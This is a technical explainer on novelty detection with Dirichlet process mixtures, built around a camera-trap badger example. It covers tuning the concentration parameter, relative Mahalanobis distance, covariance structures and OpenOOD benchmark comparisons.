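In the running example there is only one known cause, so n̄ = 1,000 and the score is λ_1 = 2.31 − 0.495x². The threshold is log(1/1,000) = −6.91. At x = 4 the score is −5.61, which is 1.30 above the threshold, so the odds are e^1.30, or about 3.7 to 1, in favour of a badger. At x = 5 the score is −10.06, well below the threshold, so the input probably has a new cause.

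Changing α moves the threshold but does not reorder the scores, so it cannot change the AUROC. Improving the AUROC requires better features or predictive distributions. The threshold also accounts for the decline of prior novelty. When every cause has ten times as many inputs, the threshold falls by log 10, or about 2.3, so an input must have a lower score to be flagged.

The score still depends on the relative sizes of the causes. If a species has only 10 training images while the average is 1,000, its term in the sum is a hundredth of the term for an average-sized cause with the same predictive distribution. This lowers the score by up to 4.6 and makes false alarms more likely for photographs of that species. The penalty makes sense if the species is equally rare in front of the deployed camera, but it does harm if the training set merely happened to contain few pictures of it.

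### The link to relative Mahalanobis distance

Many detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the centre of a class relative to the spread of the features. In its squared form, it is

MD_k(x) = (x − x̄_k)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − x̄_k)

where Σ̂ is the average covariance within the classes, shared by all of them. With one feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the centre, so an image at x = 5 has a distance of 25 from the badgers. The detector flags an input if its distance to even the nearest class is large.

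Ren and colleagues found that this often fails when the novel inputs resemble the familiar ones. In one experiment, the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, and the novel ones came from CIFAR-10. The novel images were farther from the class centres than the familiar images in about 120 directions of the feature space. In the other directions, both were about equally far from the centres, but those directions still made up much of the total distance.

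Directions that carry no information about novelty can hide a real difference. Seven hundred such directions, if independent, contribute roughly 700 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of about 37. A displacement of five standard deviations in one informative direction adds only 25.

Their remedy is to subtract the distance from a background model, which is a single normal distribution fitted to all the training inputs without regard to class. With the sign that Linderman and colleagues use, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

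RMD_k(x) = MD_0(x) − MD_k(x)

where MD_0 is the distance to the background model, and an input's score is its largest RMD_k. In a direction where all classes have the same centre, the overall variance equals the variance within each class, so the two distances cancel. In a direction where the class centres are spread out, the overall variance is much larger. MD_0 is then small, and a displacement from every class still counts. Ren and colleagues checked this on simulated data with one informative direction, and the AUROC rose from 83% to 100%. With networks fine-tuned on the familiar classes, the advantage was often smaller or absent.

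The relative distance is itself a log likelihood ratio in disguise. Half of RMD_k, plus a constant, is the log of the density under class k divided by the density under the background model. This closely resembles λ_k, and Linderman and colleagues prove how close the resulting scores are. They assume K classes of equal size with one shared covariance, and class centres drawn from a normal base distribution. For any small margin δ, the mixture score then differs from half the relative Mahalanobis score, after a constant shift, by less than δ + log K, with probability as close to 1 as desired. Two conditions must hold:

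- The classes are well separated, meaning that the variance within a class is small compared with the variance of the base distribution in every direction.
- Each class has many inputs, so that its centre is almost certain.

These conditions are demanding when there are many features. In the proof, the bound on one error term is D/n, where n is the number of inputs per class. With 768 features and 1,000 inputs per class, this is still 0.77. Another bound is D times the largest ratio of within-class variance to base variance, so that ratio would have to be well below 1/768. If the designer sets the base covariance to the overall covariance of the data, the ratio is close to 1 in any direction where the classes share a centre. Those are the directions where subtracting MD_0 helps, so the theorem does not cover the case where the relative distance is most useful.

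A different base distribution largely avoids the problem. The covariance of the new-cause predictive is the covariance of the base distribution plus the covariance within a class. If the base distribution uses the covariance of the class centres and the classes are of equal size, this sum is the overall covariance, and the new-cause predictive is identical to the background model however poorly separated the classes are. Linderman and colleagues used this base distribution in their CIFAR experiments, where the average AUROCs of the two scores differed by at most 0.01 percentage points.

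The log K gap arises separately, because the relative Mahalanobis score uses only the best-fitting class, while the mixture sums over all K classes. A sum of K positive terms is between one and K times as large as its largest term, so its logarithm can be higher by up to log K. For a blurred image that fits badger and fox equally well, the gap is log 2, or 0.69. With 1,000 classes it could reach 6.9, but only for an image that fits all of them equally well. Linderman and colleagues consider the summing an advantage, and this seems right for a novelty alarm, because a photograph that could show any of five known deer species still shows something familiar.

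The relative distance also works only when there are several classes. If the training set contains only badgers, the background model and the badger class are the same normal distribution, so every image scores zero. The mixture can still flag the image at x = 5, because the designer separately specifies where the centre of a new cause might lie.

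## Setting the concentration parameter

The running example has one known cause, with 1,000 badger images centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a new species arrives whose images are centred on 5, with the same standard deviation. The program flags an image when a new cause is more probable than the badger cause. Setting the two products from the scoring rule equal gives the boundary:

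x² = 2.02 × [ln(1,000/α) + 2.31]

A larger α brings the boundary closer to the badgers:

| α | Distance of the boundary from 0 | False alarms per million badger images | Missed novelties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.83 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 4.32 | 16 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.74 | 185 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.05 | 2,270 | 3% |

At 30,000 badger images a day, α = 1 gives a false alarm about every two days and α = 100 gives about 68 a day. As α grows, each further reduction in missed novelties adds more false alarms. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 lowers the miss rate by 18 percentage points and adds about 15 false alarms per million images, while raising it from 10 to 100 lowers the miss rate by 8 points and adds about 2,100.

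### Weighing the two errors

The best row depends on what each error costs. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed novelty, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging an input x then has an expected cost of C_F × P(known | x), and not flagging it has an expected cost of C_M × P(new | x). Flagging is cheaper when

P(new | x) > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the limit is 1/2, as in the table. If a false alarm wastes one minute of a reviewer's time and a missed novelty does as much harm as wasting 100 minutes, the limit falls to 1/101, or about 1%.

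Lowering the limit in this way has the same effect on the flags as multiplying α by C_M/C_F. With α = 1 and these values of C_M and C_F, the boundary is therefore the one in the row for α = 100. As a check, suppose a million images include 1,000 of the new species, which is about the proportion that α = 1 implies. The total time lost to errors is then about 43,000 minutes in the first row, 25,000 in the second, 11,000 in the third and 4,800 in the last. Raising α to 1,000 would increase the total to about 31,000 minutes, nearly all from false alarms.

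Changing the limit is still better than building the costs into α. A designer who sets α = 100 to express the costs gets the same flags, but the model gives a new cause a prior probability of 9% instead of 0.1%, which will mislead anyone who reads its output as a probability.

The cost of missing one image, C_M, also depends on whether the same source will produce more images. With α = 1, the program misses a quarter of the images of the new species, but it has only about a 0.1% chance of missing all of the first five, if the images are independent and the misses do not change the badger cause much. A car may have only one chance to detect an unfamiliar obstacle, so C_M should be much higher there.

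### What α can change

Linderman and colleagues showed that, as long as the known causes stay fixed, α only moves the threshold. The AUROC in the example is therefore 0.9996 in every row of the table.

This stops being true once the program adds new causes to the model. Suppose an image arrives at x = 4.2. With α = 1 it falls inside the boundary and joins the badgers. With α = 10 it falls outside and starts a cause of its own. Two more images then arrive, at 4.6 and −4.4, and the probability that each comes from a source not yet in the model is:

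| α | Image at 4.6 | Image at −4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 56% | 93% |

With α = 1, the image at 4.6 looks more novel because it is farther from the badgers. With α = 10, it looks less novel because it may belong to the cause that the earlier image started. The AUROC over a stream can therefore depend on α.

The table also suggests how a large α can split one species across several causes. With α = 10, the image at 4.6 has a 42% probability of belonging to the newly started cause and a 56% probability of starting another. A program that picks the most probable option would create two groups for what may be one species.

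### From the expected number of new causes

Someone who knows the site may be able to estimate how often new species turn up. After n inputs, the expected number of new causes among the next m is approximately

α × ln[(n + α + m) / (n + α)]

If an ecologist expects one new species in the next 10,000 images and the model has 1,000 badger images, α is about 0.42. If the model had a million badger images, the same expectation would give an α of about 100. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without the image count, and copying one from another project can change the expected number of new causes by a factor of hundreds.

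A designer can also set α from the number of categories in an existing collection. If each category counts as one cause, the formula gives α ≈ 197 for SpeciesNet's 65 million training images and 2,498 categories.

This approach requires no examples of novel inputs. Its weakness is that α controls both the number of causes and their relative sizes. Under the Chinese restaurant process, two randomly chosen inputs share a cause with probability 1/(1 + α). An ecologist who expects seven or eight species in 1,000 images would choose α = 1, which implies that two random images show the same species half the time. If she thinks they match only a tenth of the time, she would need α = 9, which raises the expected number of species to 43.

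*Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Lee, 2026) addresses this conflict for studies such as multisite educational trials, where the number of sites is known in advance. The method converts an expected number of clusters, and the analyst's uncertainty about it, into a prior over α. The analyst then checks the cluster sizes this prior implies. If they seem wrong, a second step finds a compromise between the analyst's judgements about the number of clusters and about their sizes, and reports what it implies for each.

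### Learning α from the data

Lee's prior is a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive numbers. Its density is proportional to α^(a−1) e^(−bα), where a is the shape and b the rate, and its mean is a/b. *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) follows Escobar and West (1995) in using a = 2 and b = 4 (mean 0.5). It also tries a = 1 with b = 3 (mean 0.33), which favours fewer clusters, and a = 1 with b = 1 (mean 1), which is vaguer. It compares the priors by the mean and variance of the number of clusters that each implies for the paper's data sets, which are easier to judge than α itself.

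The data can then update the prior. By the formula for the probability of a grouping, the likelihood of α given n inputs in K causes is proportional to

α^K / [α(α + 1) … (α + n − 1)]

The sizes of the causes don't appear, so the data inform α only through n and K. Escobar and West gave a way to draw values from the resulting posterior, which a program can run alongside the grouping of the inputs. Each round has three steps:

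1. Draw a number η between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α + 1, n) distribution, using the current α.
2. Choose the shape a + K or the shape a + K − 1, with odds of (a + K − 1) to n(b − ln η).
3. Draw the new α from a gamma distribution with that shape and the rate b − ln η.

*A Gibbs Sampler for Multivariate Linear Regression* (2015) also puts a gamma prior on the concentration parameter α and averages over it, in a model where a Dirichlet process describes the inputs to a regression. This avoids committing to one value and lets α rise if a stream keeps producing new causes.

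Learning α can go badly wrong when the data come from a curated training set. In the running example, all 1,000 images belong to one cause. Under a gamma prior with a = b = 1, the update lowers the mean of α from 1 to about 0.12. The boundary moves out to 4.79, and the program misses 42% of the new species instead of 25%. The training set has only one cause because someone chose to collect badger photographs, which is no evidence about what will walk past the camera. Learning α makes more sense on unselected deployment images, where K counts the causes that turned up.

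In Lee's simulations and applications, the choice of gamma prior could also change the inferred number of clusters considerably, even when the estimates for individual units changed little. This is a bigger problem for novelty detection than for many other uses of these models, because the number of clusters is close to what the user wants to know.

### Tuning on held-out inputs

A team with a fixed reviewing budget can start from the number of false alarms it can afford. Suppose that number is ten a day among 30,000 images. The team scores 30,000 images of known species that played no part in fitting the model, and finds the score below which only ten of them fall. Since the threshold is ln(α/n̄), where n̄ is the average number of inputs per cause, it then sets

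α = n̄ × e^score

If the badger features are exactly normal, the boundary is at about 3.59 and α is about 17. The advantage of this method is that it doesn't require normal features. If they instead followed a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the boundary for α = 1 would give about 700 false alarms per million instead of 16. A team that relied on the formula would miss this difference, which tuning α on real images would reveal.

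Because the estimate rests on only ten images, the true false-alarm rate could easily be a third higher or lower than the target by chance alone. The held-out images must also resemble those in deployment. For example, images from last summer are of little use for estimating the false-alarm rate in snow. The team has to repeat the procedure whenever it changes the base distribution, because the same α then corresponds to a different boundary.

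A false-alarm target also leaves the rate of missed novelties unknown. A team can estimate this rate by holding out each known class in turn. With twenty known species, for example, it removes the first, fits the model to the other nineteen, and counts how many images of the removed species the model assigns to a known cause at each value of α. It repeats this for the other species and chooses the α with the lowest average loss over both kinds of error.

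The main danger is that the network has already trained on the removed species and learned features that separate it from the others, which it has not been trained to do for a new species. Retraining the network without each species avoids this but requires twenty training runs. The known species may also be easier than the new ones, for instance if the team has already labelled every common animal and only small, nocturnal ones remain. The method also doesn't work with a single known class, because removing the badgers from the running example leaves nothing to compare against.

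### α as a standard of evidence

Shotwell and Slate (2011), in *Bayesian Outlier Detection with Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, search for the most probable grouping of a whole data set and treat the inputs in very small groups, including groups of one, as outliers. They interpret α as setting how large a Bayes factor is needed to favor a grouping with outliers over a class of groupings with fewer or none. This factor is the probability of the data under the grouping with outliers divided by their probability under the other class.

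The prior odds that a doubtful image forms its own cluster rather than joining the 1,000 badgers are α to 1,000. The image therefore counts as an outlier when the Bayes factor in favor of a separate cluster exceeds 1,000/α, which is 100 when α = 10 and 1,000 when α = 1. An image at x = 4 has a Bayes factor of about 272, so it counts as an outlier when α = 10 but not when α = 1.

This reading also explains why α matters less when a new source keeps returning. The prior probability of a grouping contains one factor of α for each group, not one for each image. Suppose three images arrive at x = 4, and each would join the badgers if it arrived alone and α = 1. The prior odds of putting all three in one new group rather than with the badgers are about 2α to a billion. The Bayes factor is about 1.3 billion in favor of the new group, because a new cause that produced one image near 4 would be likely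 to produce two more there. The posterior odds are therefore 2.6α to 1, so the new group is more probable when α = 1.

With four such images the odds are about 19α to 1, so the new group is more probable even if α = 0.1. Reducing α by a factor of ten delays the discovery by one image. The program must be able to revise its earlier assignments, because if they were permanent, it would already have put the first images among the badgers.

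### The DP-means limit

In one limiting case, α turns into a plain cut-off on distance. Kulis and Jordan derived the resulting algorithm, called DP-means, in *Revisiting k-means* (2012). Suppose each cause has variance σ² in every one of D features, and the base distribution gives the centres a variance of s². Now choose a positive number λ and tie α to σ² as follows:

α = (1 + s²/σ²)^(D/2) × e^(−λ/(2σ²))

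We take the logarithm of each product in the scoring rule, multiply it by 2σ², and let σ² shrink to zero. Apart from a term common to all the products, the result is minus the squared distance from x to the cause's centre for a known cause, and −λ for a new cause. An input therefore starts a new cause when its squared distance from every known centre exceeds λ. The counts n_k drop out because 2σ² × ln n_k tends to zero.

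DP-means alternates between assigning inputs by this rule and moving each centre to the average of its inputs, like k-means but without a fixed number of groups. It reduces the sum of squared distances between inputs and their centres, plus a penalty of λ for each group. The algorithm is fast, and a distance is easier to choose than α if the designer knows how far apart two badger images can be.

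α itself loses its meaning in this limit. To keep the cut-off at a distance of 4 in one dimension with s = 10, α has to be about 0.003 when σ = 1 and 0.0000000000003 when σ = 0.5. No one would reach the second value by asking how often new species appear.

The limit also gives every group the same radius, regardless of how many images it has or how much they vary. Gu and colleagues measured how much a related simplification hurt the performance of their category-discovery system, DP-BOA. They replaced its comparison of probabilities with a fixed Mahalanobis distance cut-off tuned on held-out training data.

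Each version's accuracy is the percentage of images it put in the right category, with each group matched to at most one true category so that this percentage is as high as possible. Overall accuracy fell from 59.0% to 45.2% on OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds), from 53.4% to 36.8% on CUB (bird species), and from 50.7% to 44.4% on Animalia (mixed animal species).

A third version kept the full predictive distributions but started a new category whenever the probability of the best existing one fell below a tuned threshold. It reached 57.8%, 50.8% and 48.6%. Most of the loss from using a fixed distance therefore came from giving up the predictive distributions. Only one to three points depended on how the program decided to start a new category.

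### Why α is weak in high dimensions

A network's features usually have hundreds of dimensions, so the densities vary far more than α does. Multiplying α by a million adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, to the log odds of a new cause. In the running example, a shift this large would make the model classify an obvious badger as a new species, but with 768 features, as in DP-BOA, it may change very little.

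In Gu and colleagues' estimates for CUB, a new cause has about 51 times the variance of a known one, averaged over the features. If the ratio were 51 in every direction and the distributions were normal, the log density of a typical bird from a known species would be about 1,500 higher under its own category than under a new cause. Subtracting 13.8 from 1,500 makes no practical difference, because only images whose log odds are within 13.8 of the boundary can change classification.

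The base distribution has a much greater effect. Suppose the new-cause predictive is normal and the designer doubles its standard deviation in every direction. With one feature, this roughly halves the density of a new cause at x = 5, and multiplying α by 1.8 would compensate. With 768 features, the density at the centre falls by a factor of 2⁷⁶⁸, so its logarithm drops by 532. At a typical distance from the centre, the drop is smaller by 288 because the input is now closer to the centre relative to the spread. The log density there still falls by 244, and compensating would require multiplying α by about 10¹⁰⁶.

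Heavy tails reduce this sensitivity. For an input at the same distance, doubling the scale of a Student-t predictive lowers the log density by about 35 with 52 degrees of freedom, but by only 7 with nine. DP-BOA's settings give 52 degrees of freedom on its largest data sets and about nine on CUB. A millionfold change in α can therefore matter even when compared with a change in scale. But a designer who uses normal distributions in high dimensions can't expect α to correct a poorly chosen base distribution.

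### Sensitivity in DP-BOA

DP-BOA's default is α = 10⁻⁹. On CUB, the system starts with about 1,500 labelled images of 100 species and then processes about 4,500 more. Under the prior alone, the expected number of new categories is about one billionth. The images contained 100 new species, and the system created 75 new categories. The densities clearly outweighed the prior, so α acted as a small correction to them rather than as a belief about how often new species appear.

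Gu and colleagues varied α from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ and also varied two parameters of the prior on each category's centre and covariance. One is κ₀, the weight of the prior centre, which also sets how widely new centres can scatter. The other is n₀, which equals the prior's degrees of freedom minus the number of features minus 1. The table gives the lowest and highest overall accuracy over each range of fixed values:

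| Parameter | Range | Animalia | CUB | OxfordPets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ | 48.8–51.2% | 52.4–53.5% | 58.3–61.4% |
| n₀ | 5 to 50 | 40.7–51.4% | 39.9–55.4% | 54.4–60.8% |
| κ₀ | 10⁻⁶ to 1 | 37.2–48.0% | 38.8–52.8% | 47.8–59.6% |

A millionfold change in α shifts overall accuracy by at most 3.1 points, while a tenfold change in n₀ shifts it by up to 15.5. A millionfold change in κ₀ lowers it by 10.8 to 14 points. Removing the prior weights, so that neither α nor category size has any effect, lowers overall accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.7 points.

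Changing n₀ has a large effect partly because it enters both sides of the comparison. It affects the tails of the new-cause predictive, and it weights the average covariance of all known categories against a category's own images. On CUB, a known species has only about 15 labelled images, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions, so this weight largely determines the shape of the category. The best value in the table was 5 on CUB and 25 on the other two sets, so Gu and colleagues set n₀ to half the average number of images per known category, up to a maximum of 50.

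However, overall accuracy can hide a shift between the two kinds of error. On OxfordPets, reducing α from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises accuracy on known breeds from 60.9% to 65.1% and lowers accuracy on new breeds from 61.1% to 54.7%. This trade-off is expected, since a smaller α makes new categories rarer. Over three runs at the default setting, the standard deviations were 2.6 points for known breeds and 3.3 for new ones, so comparing only the two end values would give weak evidence. But known accuracy rises and new accuracy falls at each of the six steps between them, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Animalia and CUB don't show this pattern.

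Capping n₀ at 50 has a larger effect of the same kind. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 categories of everyday photographs, removing the cap raises n₀ to about 638. Overall accuracy falls only from 33.8% to 33.1%, but accuracy on known categories rises from 75.8% to 92.8% while accuracy on new ones falls from 12.7% to 3.2%. Tuning n₀ on overall accuracy alone could therefore produce a system that hardly ever recognises a new category.

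## Fitting the detector to a trained network's features

Applying the scoring rule to a trained network takes six steps: choosing a layer, preparing its features, starting one cause for each training class, choosing a form for the covariances, estimating the base distribution, and scoring inputs. Linderman and colleagues do all this using only labelled training images, so they don't need examples of novel inputs.

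### Choosing the layer and preparing the features

Detectors usually take their features from the last layer before the class scores. Linderman and colleagues take 768 features from ViT-B-16, an image transformer, and 512 from ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network. Using several layers at once requires deciding how to weight them. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes an older detector that fitted a weight for each layer on both familiar and novel images, so every collection of novel images produced its own set of weights.

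Linderman and colleagues then prepare the features as follows:

1. Subtract the average feature vector of the training set.
2. Find the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, and drop any with a variance below about 10⁻⁷.
3. Divide each remaining component by its standard deviation. This is called whitening.
4. Compute the average covariance within the classes, and rotate the axes so that the features are uncorrelated in an average class.

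After whitening, the overall variance in every direction is 1, which is the sum of the variance within classes and the variance between their centres. Suppose the camera has 1,000 badger images centred on −2 and 1,000 fox images centred on 2 along one feature, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall variance is 1 + 4 = 5. Dividing the feature by √5 leaves a variance of 0.2 within the species and 0.8 between them. If the network also has a brightness feature with the same distribution for both species, its variance after whitening is 1 within the species and 0 between them, so brightness doesn't help to tell them apart.

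These steps barely change the relative Mahalanobis distance, because it already accounts for scale and correlation. But the rotation matters for models that ignore correlations within a class.

Some recent detectors also scale each image's feature vector to length 1 before anything else. Mahalanobis++ adds this step to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Linderman and colleagues don't include this scaling when they prepare the features.

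### One cause per class

The labels already group the training images, so no clustering is necessary. For each class, the program stores the number of images and the average and scatter of their features. This treats every class as a single normal distribution, which may be a poor fit for a species photographed in both daylight and infrared. A designer could give that species two causes instead.

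### Four covariance structures

The main modelling choice is how much the classes share. The table counts the variances and covariances to estimate for K classes and D features, excluding the K × D numbers for the class centres.

| Structure | Numbers to estimate | With K = 1,000 and D = 768 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | D(D + 1)/2 | 295,296 | All classes have the same variances and correlations |
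| Full | K × D(D + 1)/2 | about 295 million | Each class has its own variances and correlations |
| Diagonal | K × D | 768,000 | Each class has its own variances, and its features are uncorrelated |
| Coupled diagonal | K × D + K | 769,000 | As for diagonal, but a class's variances tend to be large or small together |

The full covariance structure is the most flexible and the hardest to estimate. ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 1,280 training images per class. Suppose someone uses only those images to estimate one class's covariance across 768 features. If the features are normal, new images in that class will have squared Mahalanobis distances averaging about 1,280/(1,280 − 769), or 2.5, times the correct value, so familiar images will look far too unusual. With 5,000 images and 512 features, the factor is 1.11. With 500 images and 512 features, the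 estimated matrix has no inverse, so the distance is undefined.

Linderman and colleagues reduce this problem with a hierarchical prior, which pulls each class's covariance towards the average. Ignoring a small term for the uncertain centre, the estimate for class k is

Σ_k ≈ (w Σ̂ + n_k Σ̂_k) / (w + n_k), with w = ν₀ − D − 1

Here Σ̂ is the average covariance within the classes, Σ̂_k is the covariance of class k's own images, and ν₀ is the parameter that controls how closely the classes resemble each other. If w = 500 and 1,000 badger images have a variance of 2 in a direction where the average is 1, the estimated variance is (500 + 2,000)/1,500 = 1.67. A very large w brings each class's estimate close to the average covariance, while a w near 0 keeps it close to the covariance of the class's own images.

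The diagonal structure takes the same kind of average separately for each feature, each with its own weight. This helps if the classes have similar variances in some features and very different variances in others.

Linderman and colleagues added the coupled version after plotting the variances of individual ImageNet classes. A class with above-average variance in one feature usually had above-average variance in most others. The coupled model therefore gives each class a scale factor that multiplies the prior variances of all its features.

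A single scale shared by all features is easy to estimate from a few images. With ten images of a new species, the variance of one feature has a standard error of about 47%. Averaging over 768 independent features reduces the error in the shared scale to about 1.7%. The predictive density no longer has a simple formula, so the program calculates it for a grid of possible scales and takes a weighted average.

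Full covariance matrices also need more memory and computation than diagonal ones. A thousand full matrices with 768 features take about 2.4 gigabytes in single precision, and the program must invert all of them in every round of fitting. The diagonal variances alone take about 3 megabytes.

Linderman and colleagues checked whether real classes differ in covariance by comparing every pair of ImageNet classes, using the first 128 principal components. Their distance measure combines the logarithms of the variance ratios between two classes. With one feature, a class with twice the variance of another is at a distance of ln 2, or 0.69. They then simulated classes with identical true covariances to see how large the distances would be from sampling error alone. The real distances were systematically larger than the simulated ones.

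This is good evidence against exactly equal covariances, but the simulation assumed normal features. Features with heavier tails give noisier covariance estimates, which would increase the distances even if the true covariances were equal. A statistically clear difference may also be too small to improve detection.

### Estimating the base distribution

The known classes serve as a sample of what a new class might look like. In the hierarchical models, the prior centre μ₀ is the overall average of the training features, and the average class covariance is Σ̂. The two remaining parameters are ν₀ and κ₀. A smaller κ₀ allows new centres to lie farther from μ₀.

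Linderman and colleagues estimate ν₀ and κ₀ with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Each round calculates the posterior for every class's centre and covariance, then chooses the values that best fit those posteriors. They recommend starting with ν₀ near the average number of images per class and κ₀ near 0. About ten rounds are typically enough, and these take minutes.

When the classes have many images, the estimate of κ₀ is close to

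κ₀ ≈ 1 / (average squared distance of the class centres from μ₀, in units of within-class variance)

This average is over features as well as classes. For the feature that separates badgers from foxes, the squared distance is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so κ₀ = 0.25 and the prior variance of a new centre is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. Adding the within-class variance of 0.2 gives a predictive variance of 1 for a new cause, which matches the overall variance of the training images.

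The full model, however, has a single κ₀ for all features. With brightness included, the average of 4 and 0 is 2, so κ₀ becomes 0.5. The new-cause predictive variance is then 0.6 for the useful feature and 3 for brightness, when both should be 1. If a badger photograph were three standard deviations brighter than average, its brightness would multiply its odds of being new by about 12, even though brightness is unrelated to species. The diagonal models avoid this by estimating a separate κ₀ for each feature.

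The shared model takes the covariance of new centres directly as an input. Linderman and colleagues used the covariance of the class centres for CIFAR, but for ImageNet they used the covariance of all the training data because it improved performance. This is a little surprising, since it counts the variance within classes twice. If they judged the improvement on the benchmark's own novel images, the reported result is slightly optimistic.

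A base distribution learned from few classes can cause the detector to miss some new ones. The centres of ten classes differ in at most nine directions, even if the network has 512 features. If new centres can vary only in those nine directions, a new species' difference in any other direction adds almost no evidence that it is new, because the predictions under the known and new causes are nearly the same there. With only badgers and foxes, the centres differ in just one direction. When there are few classes, it is better to widen the base distribution by hand or borrow centres from a larger labelled collection.

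The program uses these estimates to compute the known-cause and new-cause predictive densities, then combines them in the score from the earlier section. It should work with log densities, because a density over 768 features can be too small for a computer to represent.

### The synthetic study

Linderman and colleagues first tested the models on simulated data with two features, ten classes and 20 training inputs per class. They drew the novel inputs from the new-cause predictive distribution and varied how much the covariances differed between classes. When the covariances differed a lot, the hierarchical models clearly outperformed the relative Mahalanobis distance, and the full model did best. The shared model matched the relative Mahalanobis distance throughout, as the theory predicts.

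A second test compared the models with a simpler method, a relative distance that uses each class's own covariance, with no sharing between classes. This method needed many inputs per class to do well. The hierarchical models did much better when inputs were scarce, but their advantage shrank as inputs accumulated. Both tests favour the mixtures because the simulated data came from the same kind of model and the novel inputs followed the assumed base distribution. The tests show when sharing can help, but a real new species may not follow that distribution.

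### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that pairs sets of familiar images with novel ones. "Near" novel images resemble the familiar ones, while "far" images, such as textures or handwritten digits, resemble them less. The table gives Linderman and colleagues' AUROCs as percentages, computed from ViT-B-16 features for ImageNet-1K and ResNet-18 features for CIFAR.

| Method | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
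|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 75.80 | 86.30 | 88.36 | 91.80 | 80.33 | 78.88 |
| Temperature scaling | 77.29 | 88.62 | 88.43 | 91.84 | 80.57 | 79.25 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.97 | 92.57 | 85.41 | 90.15 | 58.86 | 69.29 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.03 | 92.59 | 89.83 | 92.42 | 80.17 | 82.97 |
| Shared mixture | 79.28 | 92.70 | 89.83 | 92.42 | 80.17 | 82.98 |
| Full mixture | 70.66 | 86.31 | 90.63 | 93.50 | 79.22 | 81.20 |
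| Diagonal mixture | 80.60 | 90.85 | 89.14 | 90.86 | 79.22 | 82.88 |
| Coupled-diagonal mixture | 80.98 | 90.72 | 88.30 | 90.70 | 78.05 | 79.29 |

Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a constant, here 1,000, before the softmax.

No single structure scores best on every benchmark. The coupled-diagonal mixture scores highest on near ImageNet images, 0.95 points above the relative Mahalanobis distance, but is almost two points behind on far ones. The full mixture scores highest on CIFAR-10 and lowest on near ImageNet images. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling has the highest near score and the shared mixture has the highest far score.

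The gain in the near ImageNet average is also uneven across the two collections it combines. The coupled-diagonal mixture improves on the relative distance by 1.68 points on SSB-hard but by only 0.20 on NINCO.

The gain also depends on how the features are prepared. With raw ImageNet features, the coupled-diagonal mixture scores 79.48 on near images, below the relative distance's 79.98. On CIFAR-10, whitening and rotating the features lowers the mixture's near score from 90.06 to 88.30.

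On ImageNet, the same preparation hurts the softmax baselines. Temperature scaling reaches 79.98 on raw features but 77.29 on prepared ones, so the coupled-diagonal mixture's advantage is about one point rather than the 3.7 points implied by the table.

These gains are small, but the full mixture's lead of 0.80 on CIFAR-10 is probably more than training noise. Linderman and colleagues repeated that experiment with three trained networks, and the near scores of the full mixture and the relative distance had standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.28. The ImageNet comparison uses one network, so it is unclear whether the lead there would carry over to another.

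The main table has only four baselines, but an appendix adds a few results from the public OpenOOD leaderboard, some of which are better. SCALE, which adjusts a network's activations, scores 80.99 on near images for CIFAR-100. ReweightOOD, which changes how the network is trained, scores 91.86 on near images and 98.05 on far images for CIFAR-10, but only 71.27 on near images for CIFAR-100.

The diagonal mixtures also classify fewer test images from the known ImageNet classes correctly, about 76.5% compared with 80.4% for the shared mixture. This need not harm a deployed system, which can take its labels from the original network and use the mixture only to detect novelty.

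Linderman and colleagues suspected that the full mixture had too many parameters for ImageNet, so they repeated the test with fewer principal components. The full mixture's AUROC stopped improving at about 128 features, and the diagonal mixtures did considerably better, especially on near images. The plain diagonal mixture beat the shared one on near images at every dimension they tried, but on far images only with fewer features. They also suggest that the single ν₀ poorly describes the variation in large covariance matrices. The single κ₀ may be part of the problem too.

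### Where the models stand in 2026

Detectors applied to stronger networks now score much higher on the same near ImageNet collections. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on each of eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. With EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight, the best detector scored 92.7 on SSB-hard and 96.7 on NINCO. The coupled-diagonal mixture scored 74.47 and 87.48 with ViT-B-16.

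The difference reflects more than the quality of the detectors. EVA02-L is a larger network trained on more data, Rozumnyi and colleagues removed some wrongly labelled familiar images, and each figure is for whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that collection. The choice of network alone can have a large effect. Lee and Kang found that the average AUROC of the energy score, a common detector, ranged from 52.5 to 90.4 across 11 ImageNet networks.

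In their own comparison, from October 2026, Lee and Kang ran all the detectors on the same networks. Their score, VarRatio, compares an image's distance from the nearest class with how much its distances from all the classes vary. It needs no novel images and has no constant to tune. Averaged over the 11 networks, it scored 81.98 on near images and 93.82 on far ones, ahead of Mahalanobis++ at 79.93 and 92.28.

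The coupled-diagonal mixture's near score of 80.98 falls between the two, but it comes from a single network, so it cannot be ranked against their averages. Neither comparison includes a Dirichlet process mixture. The models are therefore competitive with related detectors on older features, but there is no good evidence here that they would outperform other detectors on the best current features. An obvious test would be to fit them to EVA02-L features scaled to length 1.

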